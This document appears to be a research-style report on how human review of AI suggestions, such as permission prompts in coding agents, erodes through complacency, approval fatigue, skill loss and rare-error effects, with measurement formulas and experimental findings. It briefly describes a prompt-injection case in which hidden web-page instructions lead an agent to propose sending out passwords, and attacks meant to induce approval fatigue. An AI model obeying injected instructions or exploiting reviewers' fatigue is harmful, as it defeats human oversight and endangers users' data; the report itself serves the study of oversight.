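# Measuring how human review of AI suggestions erodes over a deployment's lifetime

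## What it means for human review to erode

Many organizations deploy AI systems on the condition that a person checks the system's suggestions before they take effect. For example, a programmer approves an agent's commands, or a welfare officer signs off on a risk score, and either can refuse. The European Union's AI Act requires this kind of oversight for high-risk systems. Researchers who study how people work with machines have argued for more than forty years that such checking tends to weaken with use.

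A coding agent is a program built on a language model that edits files and runs commands by itself. In manual mode, it stops and asks for permission before running a command. On her first day with the agent, a software developer might read each command, work out what it would delete or send, look up an option she does not recognize, and refuse a few commands. After a year of these prompts, she might approve the same command in under a second. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that permission prompts in the company's coding agent require developers to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day, often in the middle of a project, and that many users seem to click through by reflex.

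Several explanations fit that year. The agent may have improved so much that the developer has little left to refuse. She may have stopped looking at the commands, or the number of prompts may have worn her down. She may have written so little code herself that she could no longer spot a bad command even if she looked. Her employer may have switched in the spring to another model whose faults she doesn't know. In each case, the log contains the same entry as on the first day, with her approval, her name and the time.

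### The rates and what they count

Nominal review takes place on record but would not stop a wrong suggestion. The EU's data protection supervisor, the EDPS, makes a similar distinction in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), between involvement that improves decisions and involvement that is a procedural formality or a symbolic gesture. Review erodes as it shifts from the first kind toward the second. Some review was never effective, so it could not erode. The EDPS points out that reviewers may lack the authority to override the system, or may fear the consequences if they override it and it later turns out to have been right. Under those conditions, review can be nominal from the start.

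Suppose the developer sees 100 suggested commands in a day, and ten of them are wrong, meaning that a competent colleague with time to think would reject them. She rejects eight of those ten and nine of the 90 correct ones. Her acceptance rate, the share of suggestions she lets through, is 83%. Her catch rate, the share of wrong suggestions she rejects or corrects, is 80%. Her false-rejection rate, the share of correct suggestions she rejects, is 10%.

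The tool can calculate the acceptance rate from its telemetry, the records it keeps of clicks, times, edits and approvals. To calculate the catch rate and the false-rejection rate, somebody has to establish which commands were wrong, and the telemetry does not contain that. So organizations usually have the acceptance rate and seldom the other two, although they need the catch rate to judge whether review works. They also need the false-rejection rate to interpret the catch rate, because a reviewer who rejects everything catches 100% of errors and is useless. If a reviewer instead rejects one in twenty commands at random, her catch rate and false-rejection rate are both about 5%, and her decisions carry no information about the commands.

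The override rate is the share of a system's recommendations or alerts that the person sets aside. An override rate for recommendations means something so different from one for alerts that the figure is worthless without the label, for reasons explained below.

### Where the idea comes from

Vigilance research, the study of failing attention, began when the British psychologist Norman Mackworth investigated why wartime radar operators missed signals late in a watch. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) took from this research the rule that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens.

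Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, was writing about chemical plants and flight decks. Her central irony is that a designer who automates a job because people are unreliable still leaves people the parts the designer could not automate, and also makes them monitor the machine. This monitoring is close to contradictory, because the firm installed the controller for doing the job better than the operator and now asks the operator to confirm that it is working well. If a computer decides faster than a person and weighs more factors, the person cannot check its decisions in real time and can only judge whether they look acceptable. Bainbridge added that operators will not monitor a system effectively once it has run acceptably for a long time. Forcing them to keep a written log does not help, since "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are". She also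 thought it a mistake to raise the failure rate artificially to keep operators alert, because they would then stop trusting the system.

*Ironies of Automation* is a five-page argument with little data of its own. Its operators mostly watch a continuous process that requires no response, whereas a developer at a permission prompt has to act every time. Bainbridge's remark about the log is a reason to doubt that having to act keeps the developer attentive, because writing down a reading is also a required act.

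In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed two mostly separate lines of research. One concerned complacency, meaning reduced checking of a system that has usually been right. The other concerned automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated suggestion even when available evidence contradicts it. Parasuraman and Manzey argued that attention plays a central part in both. Complacency appears when several tasks compete for a person's attention and the automated one gets too little. Automation bias produces errors of omission, where the person misses a problem because the system didn't flag it, and errors of commission, where the person follows bad advice. They found both phenomena in experts as well as beginners, which suggests that experience does not make a reviewer immune.

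Generative AI has given many more people the job of monitoring automated work. *Ironies of Generative AI* (Simkute, Tankelevitch et al., 2024) describes a shift from producing work to evaluating it, and connects the complaints of programmers who use AI assistants to the difficulties pilots and plant operators had decades earlier.

### Four processes that leave the same log

The developer may be checking less because there are fewer problems to find, in which case her trust is calibrated. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) is the source of the standard vocabulary here. It treats trust as an attitude, roughly the expectation that an agent will help you reach your goals when the outcome is uncertain and you stand to lose, and reliance as a behavior. Calibration is the match between a person's trust and the system's abilities. Trust that exceeds those abilities is overtrust, and trust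 that falls short of them is distrust. A log records only reliance, which also depends on factors such as workload and available time, so a developer with a deadline may approve commands she does not trust.

Trust can also be well calibrated on average but too high or too low for particular actions. Lee and See use "resolution" for how finely trust tracks differences in capability, and "specificity" for whether it attaches to particular parts of the system. If a developer's overall confidence in the agent is about right but she checks a database deletion as briefly as a file listing, her trust has low specificity. Her average confidence would not show that she could miss a harmful deletion.

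Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of how users oversee AI agents, described adjusting their oversight to the stakes, the time available, their interest in the task and their confidence in the AI. They accepted low-stakes output readily and were more cautious with the rest. Other accounts in the study describe oversight that slipped without the person noticing at the time. The same user can reduce oversight both deliberately and without noticing, even in one afternoon.

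Complacency and calibrated trust both start from a good record. A reviewer is complacent if she checks less than the system's reliability justifies, or if she would still check little when reliability dropped. A year of successful approvals doesn't show which one a reviewer has, because the two differ mainly when the agent goes wrong. The boundary is blurred even in principle. Someone with three agents running and a bug to fix is sensible to look at whatever is most likely to need her, yet Parasuraman and Manzey expect complacency in that same situation.

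Even calibrated trust can weaken the safeguard. If an agent's errors become very rare and the developer reasonably reads only one command in fifty, total harm may well fall even as her catch rate falls. That is acceptable for routine mistakes. But if the organization relies on her to stop the one command that wipes a production database, her review of that command has become nominal, even though her decision to read less was reasonable.

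Alert fatigue is a decline in people's response to warnings after they have received many, especially uninformative or repeated ones. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, observed that people blame it for high override rates although the concept is poorly defined, and distinguished two mechanisms. In cognitive overload, clinicians get more alerts than they have the time or mental resources to sort. In desensitization, they get used to a particular alert, which works best when new and becomes less effective over time. Overload should therefore depend on the number and quality of alerts, and desensitization on an alert's age. Removing useless alerts or lightening the workload should help with overload, while retiring old alerts or changing how they look should help with desensitization. A 2026 clinical review,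 *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, treats alert fatigue as a single construct, in which overrides rise as people shift from deliberate to rule-of-thumb thinking. That describes the state well enough, but Ancker and colleagues' distinction is more useful for finding its cause.

The counterpart for agents is called approval fatigue, in which users get used to confirmation prompts and start to approve them without scrutiny. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that the AI companies Anthropic and Perplexity both named it as a core vulnerability in their answers to a US government consultation. It also cites work at Google DeepMind, where researchers anticipate attacks designed to induce this fatigue.

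Loss of skill differs from the other forms of erosion because the reviewer may still be trying. She opens every suggestion and reads it for as long as she ever did, but does not see the fault. Bainbridge gave two reasons. People retrieve knowledge efficiently only if they use it often, and they develop the knowledge needed for unusual situations only through practice with feedback. Bainbridge also described a shorter-lived loss. Operators who ran a plant by hand would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for what the process was doing, and someone who takes over without that preparation lacks this understanding. Programmers who review generated code report something similar. One participant quoted by Simkute and colleagues did not see an error immediately and attributed this to not having written the code. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents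 Push Humans Out of the Loop*, use the phrase "oversight degrades the overseer" to describe the long-run loss.

These processes reinforce one another. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organizations that deploy many agents at once, describes reviewers who over-trust the output, tire of repeated requests until they approve by reflex, disengage, and in time may lose the knowledge the job needs. All of this can be under way long before anything visibly fails. Distinguishing the processes still matters because they need different remedies, such as breaks for fatigue, training for lost skills, and fewer warnings when too many are useless.

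### Sessions, months and organizations

The shortest period over which human review erodes is a single working session. Reviewers pay less attention and decide less carefully as prompts accumulate, and Anthropic reports that testers stopped fewer dangerous commands later in a session than at its start. Rest should reverse much of this, which is why Mitchell and colleagues propose enforced breaks and rotation between tasks.

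Over months of use, a person forms a view of what the system gets right, develops habits of approval, and gets worse at skills they no longer use. A weekend off does not reverse these changes. The person may also reconfigure the tool. Many Claude Code users write standing rules that let whole classes of commands run without a prompt. The log then stops recording those commands as decisions, and the acceptance rate covers only the commands that still require approval.

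An organization's review can become less careful on average without any reviewer changing habits, if the most careful reviewers leave and their replacements approve more. Bainbridge worried about a slower version of this. The people monitoring automated plants in 1983 were former manual operators, who relied on skills that later generations could not be expected to have. Mitchell and colleagues want to prevent an end state in which no one left in the organization understands the work well enough to oversee it.

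The system changes as well. A new model can suddenly make the trust people built on the old one too high or too low. The number of agents may also grow until they produce more than any staff could read. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest, but have not demonstrated, a feedback loop in which tired users approve whatever is fluent and easy to skim, developers train the next model on those approvals, and that model produces more output of that kind.

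Erosion within a shift and erosion over a year are easy to confuse in data. A decline in review between nine in the morning and noon isn't evidence of a decline between January and December, and review can decline steeply within every shift even when the yearly average is stable.

### Why a high override rate and a low one can both be bad signs

Clinicians who override drug alerts without reading them push the override rate up, so researchers in clinical computing worry when that rate is high. Researchers on automated decisions worry when the override rate for recommendations is close to zero, because a benefits officer who never overrides a risk score is deferring to the system. The EDPS argues that when an operator accepts an output mainly because an automated system produced it, the decision has in effect become automated. Some writers call this "quasi-automation".

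Each reading has an innocent alternative. Ancker and colleagues note that clinicians' overrides are often justified, since many alerts contain no new information. An officer who never overrides may be using an accurate system, or may have no real power to disagree with it. Acceptance of an alert is also a limited measure. In the records that Ancker and colleagues used, a reminder counted as accepted if the clinician clicked "accept" or opened the set of orders it suggested, regardless of what happened to the patient afterwards.

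The two fields study opposite results of the same lapse, in which an inattentive person gives whichever answer lets the work continue. For an alert, that usually means dismissing it, and for a recommendation or an agent's command, it means approving it. The first thing to establish about any override rate is therefore which response lets the person continue working.

A developer's agent might propose a command on the same screen where a security scanner warns about it. If she is in a hurry, she might approve the command and dismiss the warning without checking either. Her override rate would then fall for recommendations and rise for alerts, so a company that pooled the two could see a flat rate all year even as review eroded.

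## Why a rising acceptance rate does not prove that review has decayed

A company can track its coding agent's acceptance rate each month from telemetry. If the rate rises from 87.5% to 91.25% over a year, developers may have stopped looking at what they approve, but a better agent would produce the same rise even if the developers hadn't changed.

### One observed number and three unknown ones

A suggestion gets through in one of two ways. Either it is correct and the reviewer does not reject it by mistake, or it is wrong and the reviewer fails to catch it. Call the share of wrong suggestions *e*, the false-rejection rate *f* and the catch rate *d*. Correct suggestions make up 1 − *e* of the total, and the reviewer lets through 1 − *f* of them. Wrong suggestions make up *e*, and the reviewer lets through 1 − *d* of them. The acceptance rate *A* is the sum:

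*A* = (1 − *e*)(1 − *f*) + *e*(1 − *d*)

The telemetry supplies only *A*, and one equation cannot determine three unknowns. The organization cares most about the last term, *e*(1 − *d*), the share of all suggestions that are wrong but accepted.

Suppose that at the start of the year 10% of suggestions are wrong, and reviewers have a false-rejection rate of 5% and a catch rate of 80%. Of 1,000 suggestions, they accept 855 of the 900 correct ones and 20 of the 100 wrong ones, for a total of 875, or 87.5%. The table shows this starting point and four ways the year could go.

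| What happened | Wrong suggestions (*e*) | False-rejection rate (*f*) | Catch rate (*d*) | Acceptance rate (*A*) | Errors let through per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the year | 10% | 5% | 80% | 87.5% | 20 |
| The agent improved | 5% | 5% | 80% | 91.25% | 10 |
| Reviewers objected less often | 10% | 3% | 60.5% | 91.25% | 39.5 |
| Reviewers approved three in ten unread | 10% | 3.5% | 56% | 91.25% | 44 |
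| The agent got worse and reviewers caught less | 15% | 5% | 55% | 87.5% | 67.5 |

The three middle rows have the same acceptance rate, but the number of errors that get through ranges from 10 to 44. In the last row, the acceptance rate is the same as at the start of the year, but more than three times as many errors get through. Neither a rising rate nor a flat one is therefore enough to tell whether review has decayed.

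Auditing only the rejected suggestions is even more misleading. When the agent improves, 40 of the 87.5 rejections per 1,000 suggestions are justified, or 46%. When reviewers object less often, 60.5 of the 87.5 are justified, or 69%. A manager who audited only the rejections would conclude that the second group of reviewers was better at catching errors, although it lets through four times as many. Someone also has to grade a random sample of the accepted suggestions. The shares of accepted and rejected suggestions that are wrong, together with *A*, are enough to calculate all three unknowns.

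Comparing the acceptance rate with the system's accuracy can sometimes settle the question with less work. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026), a study of decision support in industrial work, lists criteria for excessive reliance, and the first is an acceptance rate above the system's accuracy. If an agent is right 90% of the time and reviewers accept 91.25% of its suggestions, at least 12.5 errors per 1,000 suggestions must be getting through. But a rate at or below the accuracy does not show that review is working. A reviewer who rejects one suggestion in ten at random accepts 90%, so she passes the test, yet she catches only 10% of the errors. Another criterion is a higher acceptance rate for wrong suggestions than for correct ones. In the notation above, that means *d* is smaller than *f*, so the reviewer is doing worse than chance, but a reviewer can be nearly useless without meeting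 this criterion.

Acceptance is also an imperfect measure of reliance. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) define reliance as the probability that a person goes with the AI's answer when it differs from their own. A plain acceptance rate includes cases where the reviewer would have done the same thing unaided. If an agent comes to write code more like its reviewers' own, they will accept more of it without deferring to it more. Measuring reliance by this definition requires recording the reviewer's answer before she sees the suggestion, which deployed tools almost never do.

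### Sensitivity and the threshold for objecting

Signal detection theory describes how people decide whether something is present when the evidence is uncertain. A developer reviewing commands is deciding whether each one contains an error, and she objects when it looks suspicious enough. Wrong commands look more suspicious on average, but some correct ones look alarming and some wrong ones look routine.

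Her performance then depends on her sensitivity, which is how different wrong and correct commands look to her, and her threshold, which is how suspicious a command must look before she objects. If she raises the threshold, she objects to fewer commands of both kinds, so her catch rate and her false-rejection rate both fall. If her sensitivity drops, she confuses the two kinds more often.

Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, use the theory to score people who check AI output. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to human oversight in general. The standard formulas are:

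sensitivity = z(*d*) − z(*f*)

threshold = −½ [z(*d*) + z(*f*)]

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations. The reviewers at the start of the year have a sensitivity of about 2.5. The formulas can fail when there are few errors to find. A reviewer who catches five out of five would have infinite sensitivity, so Peh and colleagues add half a count to both the catches and the misses, which gives 5.5 out of 6, or 92%.

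If the starting reviewers keep their sensitivity but raise their threshold for rejection until they accept 91.25% of suggestions, they catch only about 68% of errors and wrongly reject about 2.2% of correct suggestions. About 32 errors per 1,000 suggestions get through. If they instead keep their threshold but their sensitivity falls to 2.0, they catch about 72% of errors and wrongly reject about 8% of correct suggestions. About 27 errors per 1,000 suggestions get through, and the acceptance rate falls to 85.5%, so a team that is losing its skills can look stricter in the log.

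Lower sensitivity and a higher threshold for objecting call for different remedies. A reviewer with good sensitivity but too high a threshold can already tell good commands from bad ones. She needs a reason to object more readily, such as accurate figures on how often the agent fails or a larger stake in the result. If her sensitivity is low, telling her to be stricter makes her reject more correct work along with the errors. She needs practice, more time, or better evidence on the screen. Mitchell and colleagues cite experienced developers who treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Such shortcuts lower sensitivity because they rely on weaker evidence, and judging a misleading plan more strictly would not help much.

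Guo and colleagues divide lost payoff in a related way. "Reliance loss" comes from following the AI too often or too rarely overall, and "discrimination loss" from following it on the wrong occasions. People can follow the AI about as often as they should but choose the cases badly, which reconciles two findings from earlier experiments. Teams of a person and an AI often did worse than the AI alone, which suggested that people relied on it too little, yet the main source of loss was people accepting its wrong answers. For people with mistaken beliefs about the AI's accuracy, Guo and colleagues suggest showing them its record. For people who fail to use the information in front of them, they suggest better displays, better incentives, or interfaces that make people think before answering.

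A change in sensitivity or threshold does not by itself identify the cause. If reviewers approve three in ten suggestions unread and judge the rest exactly as before, their calculated sensitivity falls and their calculated threshold for rejecting a suggestion rises. To tell skipped checks from lost skill, an organization could test what the same reviewers catch when they have plenty of time and a good reason to look.

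Interface design can also move the threshold. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) asked 290 people to judge whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme. Some had no AI, some saw recommendations from a simulated AI that was right 70% of the time, and one group explored the evidence without a recommendation. People who saw recommendations needed less evidence to report a theme than people without AI, although accuracy and sensitivity did not differ significantly between the groups. In two of the three groups with recommendations, the threshold also fell between the ten training trials and the ten test trials. This threshold is for reporting a theme, not for objecting to the AI, and the change happened within about half an hour. Still, the experiment shows that a design can change the pattern of people's errors while their overall accuracy stays about the same.

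A higher threshold is not always a fault. Peh and colleagues give the standard formula for the best one:

best threshold = (share correct ÷ share wrong) × (value of leaving correct work alone + cost of a false objection) ÷ (value of a catch + cost of a miss)

This version of the threshold is a likelihood ratio, meaning how many times more typical of a wrong suggestion than of a right one the evidence must be before the reviewer should object. The first factor is 9 when 10% of suggestions are wrong and 19 when 5% are wrong, so the evidence has to be about twice as strong. If reviewers started with the best threshold for a 10% error rate, moving to the best threshold for 5% lowers their catch rate from 80% to about 71%, with no loss of skill or care. About 15 errors per 1,000 suggestions get through instead of 20. This is one reason to expect the prevalence effect, in which people miss more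 targets when targets are rare. It also means that even a measured fall in the catch rate doesn't show whether review has become worse than it should be.

### When checking less is the best choice, and for whom

In the threshold formula, the reviewer's evidence is fixed, but reviewers also choose how much evidence to gather. Reading a command closely takes time, and if the agent is nearly always right, most close readings will find no error.

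*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models checking as a search. Suppose a draft is wrong with probability *e*, and a reviewer takes five minutes on average to find an error when there is one. The first minute of checking then finds an error with a probability of roughly *e*/5. An error takes 10 minutes to repair if the reviewer catches it and 600 minutes to sort out later if not, so each catch saves 590 minutes. The first minute therefore saves more time than it takes only if *e*/5 × 590 is more than 1, so *e* must be above about 0.85%. Below that rate, not checking at all takes the least time on average.

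In the model, a reviewer who knows the AI's true error rate checks each draft until the chance of a remaining error has fallen to 0.85%, then stops. The share of drafts that go out with an error is therefore 0.85% whether the AI is wrong 10% of the time or 1% of the time. Her catch rate falls from about 92% in the first case to about 15% in the second, but the organization is no worse off. A more accurate AI saves her time without reducing the errors that get through, until its error rate falls below 0.85% and she should stop checking altogether.

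All of this assumes that the reviewer counts the full 600 minutes. Lijo notes that the later cost is "paid by someone, often someone else". If the reviewer bears only 110 of those minutes, and customers and colleagues in another department bear the rest, a catch saves her 100 minutes rather than 590. Checking then saves her time overall only when more than 5% of drafts are wrong.

If an AI is wrong exactly 5% of the time, a reviewer who doesn't check its drafts loses 5.5 minutes per draft on average. The company would benefit most if she spent about nine minutes checking each one, but she would then lose about 10 minutes per draft, including repairs and the remaining errors, so she does better by not checking. Counting her time, the company loses 30 minutes per draft if she doesn't check and about 14 if she does. Her review has become nominal even though she has judged her own interests correctly.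 If the AI's error rate falls to 0.5%, the conflict disappears, because the company then expects to lose three minutes per unchecked draft and any checking would take more time than it saved.

Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, prove a more general version. In their model, a worker decides whether to hand a task to an AI and how hard to check the result, and the worker and the institution have separate gains from success and losses from failure. Some workers check less than the institution would want, although nobody in the model is biased or misinformed. A tiny change in a worker's ability to verify, or in the AI's quality, can also shift the worker's best choice from careful checking to none. Checking can therefore drop suddenly without a sudden cause, and a reviewer who has checked steadily for a year may be close to the point where it is no longer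 worth the effort to her.

Paying reviewers for accurate results becomes a more expensive remedy as the AI improves. If the AI's error rate is *e* and reviewers catch a share *d* of the errors, the final work is right 1 − *e*(1 − *d*) of the time, compared with 1 − *e* without checking. At an error rate of 10%, an 80% catch rate adds eight percentage points. At 0.1% it adds only 0.08 points, so a bonus for each correct result would have to be 100 times larger to justify the same effort. Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* that under such linear payments, the cost of sustaining a given level of effort grows at least in proportion to 1/*e*. More elaborate payment rules based only on accuracy may slow the growth, but the cost still has no upper limit. They propose planting errors and paying reviewers for catching them, so that the reward doesn't depend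 on how often the AI fails.

The result extends work by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, professors at the Wharton business school. According to Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a rational organization might delay adoption instead of paying, accept occasional failures with no real oversight, or prefer a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged. The last option resembles the artificial failures that Bainbridge warned against.

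People accept fewer of an AI's wrong answers when a correct answer earns them more or when checking is easier, at least in the laboratory. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022), people looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. In one experiment, 114 people solved large mazes for a bonus of $0.01 per correct answer in one half and $0.50 in the other. They accepted fewer of the AI's wrong answers when the bonus was higher. Making the answers easier to check also helped. The 15 people whose screen drew the AI's proposed path, and turned it blue after it crossed a wall, accepted none of the wrong answers. Both results suggest that people who accept wrong answers could often have caught them but did not think it was worth the effort.

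The rational account is less convincing as a full description of how people behave. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* compares how people monitored an automated task in a flight simulator with a strategy that minimized cost in a model. That strategy didn't depend on how reliable the automation was, yet people who worked with constant, highly reliable automation monitored it at a higher cost. Reliability itself seems to have changed their behavior.

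The account also requires reviewers to know the error rate, but someone who has stopped checking cannot notice when it rises. Lijo calculates that a reviewer would have to check 352 drafts and find no errors to establish with 95% confidence that an AI's error rate is below 0.85%. A reviewer who believes the AI is ten times more reliable than it is can save about 12 minutes per draft but lose everyone combined 33.5 minutes, counting the later damage. If the reviewer believes it is ten times less reliable than it is, the loss is only about seven minutes. On these figures, an organization that does not know its AI's error rate should err on the side of checking.

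### Other reasons the rate can move

Even in a careful study, it is hard to rule out causes of a rising acceptance rate other than worse review. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, examined how 400 people reviewed pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) from AI coding agents on the code-hosting site GitHub. The approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of the reviewers' experience to 42.4% in the last tenth. Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation, but they acknowledge that all four agents they analyzed individually received updates during the period, and that they had no measure of whether the agents' code improved.

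Model updates are the hardest of these causes to exclude. Yu and colleagues found that approval of agents' pull requests rose while approval of human-written ones in the same projects fell. This is good evidence that reviewers did not become more lenient in general, but either habituation to the agents or better agents could explain it. An organization can at least record the model version with every decision and check for jumps in acceptance when the version changes. Better still, experts can grade a random sample of suggestions each quarter without seeing the reviewers' decisions, which measures *e* directly. Planted errors and second reviews can measure *d* directly. The organization can also show current reviewers a fixed set of old suggestions, so that any change in their answers cannot come from the agent.

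A change in the tasks can affect the acceptance rate in the same way as a change in the agent. Suppose an agent is wrong on 2% of routine tasks and 18% of difficult ones, and developers give it equal numbers of each. Its overall error rate is 10%. If routine tasks grow to about 81% of the total, the error rate falls to 5% and acceptance rises to 91.25%, although neither the agent nor the reviewers have changed. Harder work can affect the catch rate as well as the error rate. In the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, people who saw only the AI's answer accepted wrong answers most often on the largest mazes. Teams can control for these effects by sorting tasks by type and difficulty before the agent sees them, and comparing only tasks in the same group. Yu and colleagues checked that the median size of the pull requests had stayed flat, which is useful but limited, because a three-line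 change to a login system can be harder to review than a thousand lines of generated tests.

Staff turnover can also raise the rate. Imagine one reviewer who accepts 80% of suggestions and another who accepts 95%. If they share the work equally, the combined rate is 87.5%. If the stricter one cuts her hours and the other takes on three-quarters of the work, it rises to 91.25%. Comparing each reviewer's earlier reviews with their later ones separates this effect from a change in individuals. Yu and colleagues did this and found that approval still rose, from 30.1% to 36.8%. Turnover can still weaken review. If the stricter reviewer was also the one who caught the errors, the organization's review has become weaker, and the right response is to look at whom it hires and how it trains them.

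Interface changes can alter both how reviewers behave and what the log counts as an acceptance. A new "approve all" button may turn twenty decisions into one click that the log records as twenty acceptances. A redesigned screen may also change reviewers' threshold for objecting, as the recommendations did in Benk and Miller's experiment. The organization needs a dated record of every change to the screen and to the definition of an acceptance. If it releases a new design to a random half of its reviewers first, the other half's acceptance rate will show what the rate would have been without the new design.

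## Experiments on how repetition, time and reliability change error-catching

An experimenter chooses which items are wrong, so she can count every one that a reviewer misses, which a company with only its telemetry can't do. She can also change one condition at a time, such as how long people have been working or how often the machine fails.

### Long watches and steady automation

Mackworth's clock test of 1948 imitated a radar operator's work. Participants watched a pointer move around a dial in regular steps and had to report its occasional double steps. Detection declined by about 10% in the first half-hour, then more gradually over the rest of a two-hour session. Psychologists call this loss the vigilance decrement. Mackworth also found that a telephone call during the watch could revive performance, so at least part of the loss was quickly reversible.

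Unlike the person in the clock test, who is the only detector, a reviewer of AI output shares the job with a machine that is usually right, and that changes what she has reason to look at. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, studied this arrangement with 40 people in a PC flight simulator, over four 30-minute sessions. The participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine watched for system malfunctions, some of which it missed. For some participants, the routine's reliability stayed constant, either high or low. For others, it switched between high and low every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants whose routine had constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting its failures than those whose routine varied.

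In a second arrangement, participants only monitored the system. They detected failures very efficiently, whether or not its reliability varied. So people could see the failures but missed them when steering and fuel management competed for their attention. This is consistent with Mackworth's results, because his watchers had a single task but spent two hours looking for barely visible signals.

The constant-reliability condition is the more realistic one for AI review. A model that fails at much the same rate from week to week gives reviewers no reason to pay closer attention. A developer who approves commands while fixing something else is also more like the pilots with three tasks than those who only monitored. People employed solely to review might therefore be less complacent, but their shifts would have to be short enough to avoid the decline in detection that Mackworth found.

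### When errors become rare

Airport screeners and radiologists search for things that are rarely there. In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner found that people missed 7% of targets when half of the displays contained one, but 30% when only 1% of the displays did. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) cites these figures and lists later studies that found the same prevalence effect with letters, road hazards, baggage images, skin lesions and mammograms.

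People seem to change their behavior in two ways when targets are rare. *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026) reports that they typically make fewer false alarms as well as fewer hits, which suggests that they want more evidence before they report a target. They also stop searching sooner when they have found nothing. The models of rational checking predict both changes.

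If the effect carries over to AI output, a more accurate AI will lower its reviewers' catch rate. Suppose an agent improves from being wrong half the time to 1% of the time, and its reviewers behave like the people in the 2005 experiment. Before the improvement, 500 of every 1,000 suggestions are wrong, and the reviewers miss 35 of them. Afterward, 10 are wrong and the reviewers miss 3. The organization is much better off, even though the catch rate has fallen from 93% to 70%.

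That favorable result depends on errors becoming rarer as the agent improves, but attacks don't become rarer when the agent gets better at its ordinary work. An attacker can hide instructions in a web page that the agent will read, causing it to propose a command that sends the company's passwords to a stranger. On the same figures, reviewers who used to let through 7% of these commands would now let through 30%, and nothing would offset the increase.

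The errors an organization most fears can also be extremely rare even when errors overall are common, so a reviewer who rejects bad variable names every day isn't necessarily alert to a deleted backup. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from an airport-screening game with 78 kinds of illegal items. Players found 92% of the illegal items whose kind appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those from the 30 kinds that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. They may have missed some because they had little practice recognizing them, and an inexperienced reviewer has the same problem with a destructive command she has never seen.

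Some researchers dispute how deep the prevalence effect goes. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) traced many of the misses to haste. People had settled into answering "no" quickly, and they often caught their own mistakes when the experimenters let them correct the previous response. Review tools could therefore help by delaying an action for a few seconds or making it possible to undo. Without either, a developer who notices her mistake just after approving a command may be too late to correct it.

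Later attempts to reduce the effect have mostly disappointed. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) describes it as stubborn and notes that trained radiologists and airport security officers show it too. But all of this evidence comes from visual search, where a target such as a gun in a suitcase is hard to spot but easy to recognize. When people review AI suggestions, a harmful command is in plain sight, but it's hard to work out what it will do. People probably raise their threshold and spend less time in both cases, but the size of the effect could be quite different for code or text.

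### Dangerous commands among routine ones

The older experiments suggest that permission prompts are a poor safeguard, since bad commands are rare and the person reviewing them is busy with something else. In August 2026, Anthropic published a direct test of this. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which had no real effect if approved.

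Only 143 of the 1,053 testers (13.6%) refused the command. The company ran the same commands through auto mode, in which a classifier reviews an agent's actions in place of the user, and it blocked 937 (89%). Auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, and testers refused six that auto mode had allowed.

The testers would have added little as a second check behind auto mode. They caught six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, about 5%, compared with about 15% of the commands it blocked. Having a typical tester review the commands that auto mode let through would therefore have raised the share of dangerous commands blocked only from 89.0% to 89.6%. The comparison covers only dangerous commands, so it doesn't show how often the testers or auto mode would have stopped safe ones.

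The result most relevant to erosion is that testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people, and the difference is good evidence of decline only if the timing was random. Anthropic says the swap happened "partway through each session" but does not report how the vendor chose the moment.

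Without random placement of the dangerous command, the late group could have been less careful from the beginning. Someone who approves everything quickly gets through more of the task, and so more prompts, than someone who stops to read, which makes her more likely to meet the command after her fiftieth prompt. Anthropic also gives no counts for the early and late groups, so we can't tell how precise the 5% is.

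Even if placement was random, the drop could have several causes. The testers had been working longer, had repeated the same click many times, and had seen 50 harmless prompts in a row. That run is evidence that most prompts are harmless, and it rules out, with 95% confidence, a rate of dangerous commands above roughly 6%. Some of the decline may therefore have been calibrated trust.

Testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 95% late in one, so the decline accounts for only about 12 of every 95 late misses. Rest breaks or a limit on prompts might prevent those 12, but an organization that wanted people to stop most dangerous commands would have to find out why testers missed so many in the first few minutes.

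One possible reason is that the testers had little to lose. They were not working on their own code, and professional testers in an artificial environment may reasonably assume that no command can do much damage. Developers whose commands could affect a production database might check them more carefully. But those developers might also have approved thousands of harmless commands before, and nobody would have told them that day that they were being evaluated.

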